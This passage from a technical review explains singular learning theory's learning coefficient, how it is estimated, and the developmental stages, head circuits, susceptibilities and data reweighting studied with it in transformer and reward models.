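Each hundredfold cut in the allowed loss narrows the first range tenfold but the second only about threefold. A steeper valley, such as $100w^2$, would be narrower in every row, but it would still shrink tenfold each time, so $\lambda$ would still be ½. The coefficient is therefore closer to a count of the parameters that matter than to a measure of steepness. Each ordinary parameter adds ½, each unused one adds nothing, and one like the weight in $w^4$ adds an amount in between. This is why researchers also treat the coefficient as a measure of a model's complexity.

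The coefficient matters in the theory because of how it affects Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights instead of choosing one. After $n$ training examples, the most probable region is roughly the one with the lowest value of

$$F_n \approx n\,\ell_n(w^*) + \lambda\log n$$

where $\ell_n$ is the average loss on those examples. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.50 and a coefficient of 10, and another has a loss of 0.49 and a coefficient of 30. The simpler solution is more probable until about 20,000 examples, when the more accurate one overtakes it. A sudden switch like this is a phase transition in the theory's sense.

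### Estimating the coefficient at one checkpoint

Nobody can calculate the volume directly for a network with millions of weights. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced the coefficient as a complexity measure for deep networks, together with a way to estimate it by sampling:

$$\hat{\lambda}(w^*) = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\right)$$

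The average $\mathbb{E}$ is over settings drawn from the distribution

$$p(w) \propto \exp\left(-n\beta\,\ell_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right)$$

Here $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss, and $\gamma$ keeps the samples close to $w^*$. The sampler takes small steps down the slope of the loss and adds random noise to each. In a degenerate landscape, the sampler easily finds other settings with low loss, so the average stays low and the estimate is small. In the one-weight examples, setting $\gamma$ to zero gives an average loss of $1/(2n\beta)$ for $w^2$ and $1/(4n\beta)$ for $w^4$, so the formula gives the correct values, ½ and ¼.

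The estimate requires only one set of weights and some data, so singular learning theory and the study of training history are separable, even though the same people promoted both. A researcher can estimate a finished model's complexity without earlier checkpoints, or follow a model through training with measures that don't come from the theory. For instance, *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, 2025) found that estimates for Pythia models closely tracked how compressible the models were. That relationship concerns individual sets of weights and doesn't show the order in which anything formed.

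Using the estimator during training raises a theoretical problem, because the coefficient is defined only at a local minimum of the loss and a network partway through training is usually not at one. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, obtained stable estimates anyway by making $\gamma$ large enough, but they consider why this works an open problem. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) criticises the $\gamma$ term as ad hoc and proposes another measure of volume that needs far fewer samples.

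### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues tested whether changes in the coefficient correspond to changes inside a model. Their language model was a two-layer transformer with attention heads but no MLPs, the type in which researchers first found induction heads. It had about 3.4 million parameters and trained for 50,000 steps on roughly 5 billion tokens. They saved a checkpoint every ten steps and used every tenth one for most of the analysis.

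The researchers estimated the coefficient across training, smoothed the curve, and looked for plateaus, where the curve briefly stopped rising or falling. The plateaus divided training into five stages. They then used other measurements to find what changed in each stage.

| Stage | Steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The model learns which token tends to follow each token |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It learns common sequences of three or four tokens and starts using word position |
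| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads begin to form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

The second model, with about 52,000 parameters, learned a form of regression. Each input was a series of examples in which $y$ was a weighted sum of four numbers plus some noise. The weights in the sum differed from one series to the next, so the model had to infer them from the examples. By step 1,000 it had learned to guess zero, the best guess that ignores the examples. It learned to use the examples by step 40,000.

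Over the next two stages, up to step 320,000, the model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, and its estimated coefficient fell sharply. Many weights in its normalisation layers, which rescale activations, shrank to zero. This may explain part of the coefficient's fall, since other weights have no effect if the model multiplies their input by zero.

Across five random seeds, the language model always went through the first four stages, and the regression model always went through all five. Standard measures of the loss landscape's curvature revealed only one of the regression model's four stage boundaries.

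Checkpoints are essential to these results under the deletion test, because stages can only be identified from a sequence of measurements. Unlike grokking's progress measures, the coefficient can be computed without knowing the final mechanism, but Hoogland and colleagues identified the important stages using scores from earlier work on induction heads. The experiment therefore shows that the coefficient can be used to detect transitions researchers already know how to recognise, which is easier than discovering unfamiliar ones. The stage boundaries also depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, and how flat a plateau has to be to count as one.

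The experiments show only that degeneracy and development change at about the same time, so the paper's title goes further than the evidence when it says that degeneracy drives development. Hoogland and colleagues leave establishing a causal connection to future work.

### Whether the stages are phase transitions

In singular learning theory, a phase transition is a change in a probability distribution over weights as the number of examples grows, whereas a training run moves a single set of weights down the slope of the loss. An early objection to the programme was that an S-shaped curve during training may have nothing to do with the theory. Singh and colleagues' toy model of induction heads produces such a curve simply because three parts multiply together, so none improves quickly until the others have partly formed.

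Supporters replied that both kinds of transition depend on the same loss landscape. If training moves a network to a region with a lower loss and a higher coefficient, the theory implies that Bayesian learning would make the same move at some number of examples. Researchers can estimate the loss and the coefficient, so they can test this condition.

Some of the observed stages do not meet it, because the coefficient fell in LM3 and in the regression model's third and fourth stages. If a solution is simpler and at least as accurate, Bayesian learning should have preferred it from the start, so no switch would occur. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that differences between Bayesian learning and ordinary training may be responsible, but say that a full explanation is still missing. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) still calls the link between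 the theory and stages in ordinary training conjectural.

The founders thought the best criticism of their programme was that nobody knew how common phase transitions are. They expected to find the largest first, because a change like the onset of in-context learning affects the whole network. Smaller ones would require better tools. They acknowledged that there might be a few obvious transitions and then none until the scale of individual features, where detection could take too much computation.

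Timaeus, which Hoogland, Murfet and others founded in 2023 to pursue the programme, reports that the coefficient also reveals stages in small transformers that learn to sort lists. But a lot of structure forms gradually. The circuit for modular addition took about 8,000 epochs to form, and features in Pythia reach full strength at widely varying times. Hoogland and colleagues expect changes in larger models to be more gradual.

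One argument for concentrating on transitions anyway is that sudden changes take observers by surprise, whereas observers can extrapolate from gradual ones and have time to respond. This is a good reason to look for abrupt changes in dangerous abilities, but a weaker reason to think that abrupt changes explain most of what is inside a network.

### The multigram circuit

A coefficient for the whole model can show that something changed, but not where. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2025), Wang, Hoogland and colleagues measured the coefficient for a single head by varying only that head's weights. They also varied the data, for example by measuring a head's coefficient on code instead of ordinary training text. They studied the same kind of two-layer language model, with eight heads in each layer.

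Heads with similar functions had similar curves over training. When the researchers grouped the curves automatically, the groups matched the types they had assigned from the heads' behaviour. Heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction heads, ended with lower coefficients than heads that memorise many particular sequences.

Two induction heads had almost the same coefficient at the end of training, but one had a clearly higher coefficient when measured on code. The researchers predicted that this head specialises in the kinds of repetition found in code. Ablation supported the prediction, since removing the head mostly hurt performance on repeated patterns involving punctuation and special characters.

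Their most original finding concerned multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens that need not be adjacent, such as a pair of opening and closing brackets. A single head can learn simple multigrams, but more complex ones, such as brackets inside quotation marks inside other brackets, may require heads in different layers to work together.

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues looked for such cooperation by measuring each head's coefficient on text generated by a one-layer model, which contains only the simpler patterns. Around stage LM3, the values began to fall relative to those on ordinary text, especially for multigram heads in the first layer. This was unexpected because ablation indicated that these heads were mainly involved in predicting multigrams throughout training. The researchers suspected that the heads were shifting away from simple multigrams to support the second layer.

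They tested this idea in several ways:

- **Ablation.** At step 8,500, removing one of the first-layer heads hurt one set of multigrams. By the end of training, it mostly hurt bracket matching, as did removing a particular head in the second layer.
- **Path patching.** They cut off the first-layer multigram heads' input to that second-layer head. This began to hurt predictions of nested brackets at about the time they expected the change of role. At the end of training, it had little effect on simple brackets.
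- **Composition scores.** These measure how strongly one head reads from what another writes. The scores between first-layer and second-layer multigram heads fell during LM2 and then rose from LM4.

The researchers called the resulting arrangement the multigram circuit. By their account, heads in both layers memorise simple multigrams separately until about the end of LM3. The first-layer heads then forget some of these multigrams and begin to support the second layer, which takes on more complex patterns.

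### Could the final weights have revealed it?

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues write that even their ablations and composition scores depend on comparing results across training. That is true of the claim that heads changed roles, for which checkpoints are essential because a trained head contains no record of the multigrams it has forgotten.

The existence of the circuit is a separate claim, which can be tested in the finished model. Path patching can test whether the second-layer head needs the first layer to match nested brackets, and ablation can show that heads in both layers affect the same brackets. With eight heads in each layer, there are only 64 pairs to check. Elhage and colleagues found the induction circuit this way, from composition scores in a single trained model. Checkpoints therefore serve only as corroborating evidence that the circuit exists.

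Still, researchers had been studying two-layer attention-only models since 2021 without reporting the circuit. The best argument for training history here is that a change during training, rather than anything that stood out in the final model, helped the researchers decide where to look. This could help much more in a big model, where nobody can test every combination of components, but one discovery in a model with 16 heads is weak evidence that it would. A fairer test would give one team a new model's final weights and another team its checkpoints, then compare what they find.

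### Susceptibilities

Later work by much the same researchers has moved towards methods that examine one set of weights. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, introduced susceptibilities, which estimate how part of a model would respond to a slight change in the training data. If $q$ is the original data and $q'$ is another source, such as legal text, the changed data are a mixture:

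$$q_h = (1-h)\,q + h\,q'$$

For some measurement $\phi$ of the model, the susceptibility is the rate at which its average over nearby weight settings changes as $h$ rises from zero:

$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\langle\phi\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0} = -\text{Cov}(\phi,\,\Delta L)$$

$\Delta L$ is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the original data. The second equality makes the method practical because researchers can estimate the covariance by sampling around the existing weights, without retraining on the mixture.

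To study an attention head, Baker and colleagues let $\phi$ be the rise in loss when only that head's weights vary. They can also replace $q'$ with a single token in a particular context. If changes to the head that hurt the model overall also make the token less likely, the susceptibility is negative, and they say the head expresses the pattern. If such changes make the token more likely, the susceptibility is positive, and they say the head suppresses the pattern.

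In one study, researchers calculated susceptibilities for every head in a 3-million-parameter transformer and looked for the main patterns of variation. One shared pattern accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second, so the differences between heads were small by comparison. Even so, the method separated induction heads from multigram heads.

This result used only a single set of weights, which suggests that these types of head can be distinguished without watching them develop. However, Baker and colleagues checked their answer against labels from earlier studies of training. Susceptibilities were almost uncorrelated with the effects of ablation. The researchers take this as a sign that the method provides new information, but it also means that ablation can't easily confirm its findings.

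Researchers can also follow susceptibilities through training. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), one susceptibility changed sign just as a network gained the ability to resolve collisions. The paper also studied percolation, which concerns whether connected sites in a random pattern form a path from one side to the other. Susceptibilities indicated which data would help a network learn this. Retraining on more of those data sped up learning and retraining on fewer slowed it down, so the evidence for this finding includes the effects of changing the data, not only timing.

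### From measuring to training

*Patterning* (2026) calculates how much weight to give each training example to produce a chosen effect in a model, which is the reverse of calculating how a change in the data would affect the model. The first demonstrations used small transformers and synthetic tasks.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, applied it to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. Reward models often favour long or heavily formatted answers, whether or not they are correct. The researchers trained one, sampled around its finished weights, and estimated how each training example affected its loss on easy, normal and hard comparisons. In the hard ones, the wrong answer has the more impressive style. They then reweighted the examples and trained the model again, with five seeds:

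| Comparisons | Original accuracy | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (style favours the right answer) | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Normal (same style) | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Hard (style favours the wrong answer) | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| Overall | 66.9% | 66.4% |

The model relied less on style, as intended, but it didn't become more accurate overall. The researchers also set their target using the same benchmark they report here. Accuracy on a second benchmark fell by 1.4 points. A more detailed target raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered accuracy on the second benchmark by 4.3 points.

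The same example weights also reduced the bias in models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters without being recalculated. This suggests that they capture something about the data and not just one model. The evidence comes from a retraining experiment that used no intermediate checkpoints, so the programme's largest practical result is not developmental in the original sense.

Timaeus's founders have joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute to start Resolution, a nonprofit where singular learning theory is one of several approaches to AI alignment. Its founders hope to use the theory to identify when to intervene in training, but they expect other research to determine which behaviour to aim for.

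### Cost and scale

When Timaeus reviewed its first four months, one of its main uncertainties was whether anyone could estimate the theory's central quantities in large enough models. The early experiments needed a lot of compute for their size. Hoogland and colleagues used about 6 GPU-hours to train their language model and about 200 to estimate its coefficient across the checkpoints. With fewer samples and another type of processor, they reduced estimation to about 2 hours per run, compared with about 1.5 hours for training on that processor.

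Storage is also a problem. At four bytes per parameter, 5,000 checkpoints of that model occupy about 67 gigabytes. The same number for a 7-billion-parameter model would need 70 terabytes, even at two bytes per parameter. Saving fewer checkpoints would help, but it would make the stage boundaries less precise.

Researchers have now estimated the coefficient in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and susceptibilities in the 9-billion-parameter reward model. But these estimates are useful for interpretability only if they correspond to what the models' parts do. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested for this correspondence at all 154 checkpoints of Pythia's billion-parameter model.

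The researchers first used ablation, probes and patching to find a circuit of 26 heads and MLPs that helps the model close brackets. They then measured the landscape around each of the model's 144 heads and MLPs. Because they identified the circuit before taking these measurements, they could not have shaped their interpretation to fit them.

In the finished model, components with higher estimated coefficients tended to matter more under ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, where the researchers had not identified the circuit, the correlation was only 0.16.

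To compare changes during training, Ji and colleagues used a simpler measure of how sharply the model's predictions respond to small changes in a component's weights. Between checkpoints, changes in this measure had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of ablating the same component. But the correlation was almost the same, 0.50, when they compared each component with the typical ablation effect across the whole model. The measure therefore mostly reflected a trend shared by all components, which makes it a poor guide to when a particular part of a circuit forms.

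Another measure, closer to a count of the directions in which a component's weights can't move freely, was more specific to each component, but its correlation with the growth of the circuit's own parts was only 0.09. Ji and colleagues explain that these parts became more important by having larger effects along directions that already mattered, which doesn't change the count.

They also found a problem with the usual sampling method. Under standard settings, it moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it no longer measured the landscape near the trained model. When the samples were held close enough to avoid this, the estimates reflected almost nothing but the restriction. Ji and colleagues kept their own samples within a region where the predictions stayed nearly the same.

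These results come from one model, Pythia, on one artificial task that it learns only partially and gradually. They are compatible with the stages found in small transformers, where the changes were larger and the coefficient covered the whole network, but they make it harder to assume that the same estimates will locate new circuits in models a few hundred times larger.

Predicting a transition is harder than detecting one. Hoogland and colleagues found their stage boundaries by smoothing the coefficient's curve for a whole training run and looking for plateaus, which doesn't show that the coefficient can forecast a transition. Developers would need such a forecast to stop a dangerous ability before it forms. If they only detected the transition as it happened, they could still abort the run or return to an earlier checkpoint.
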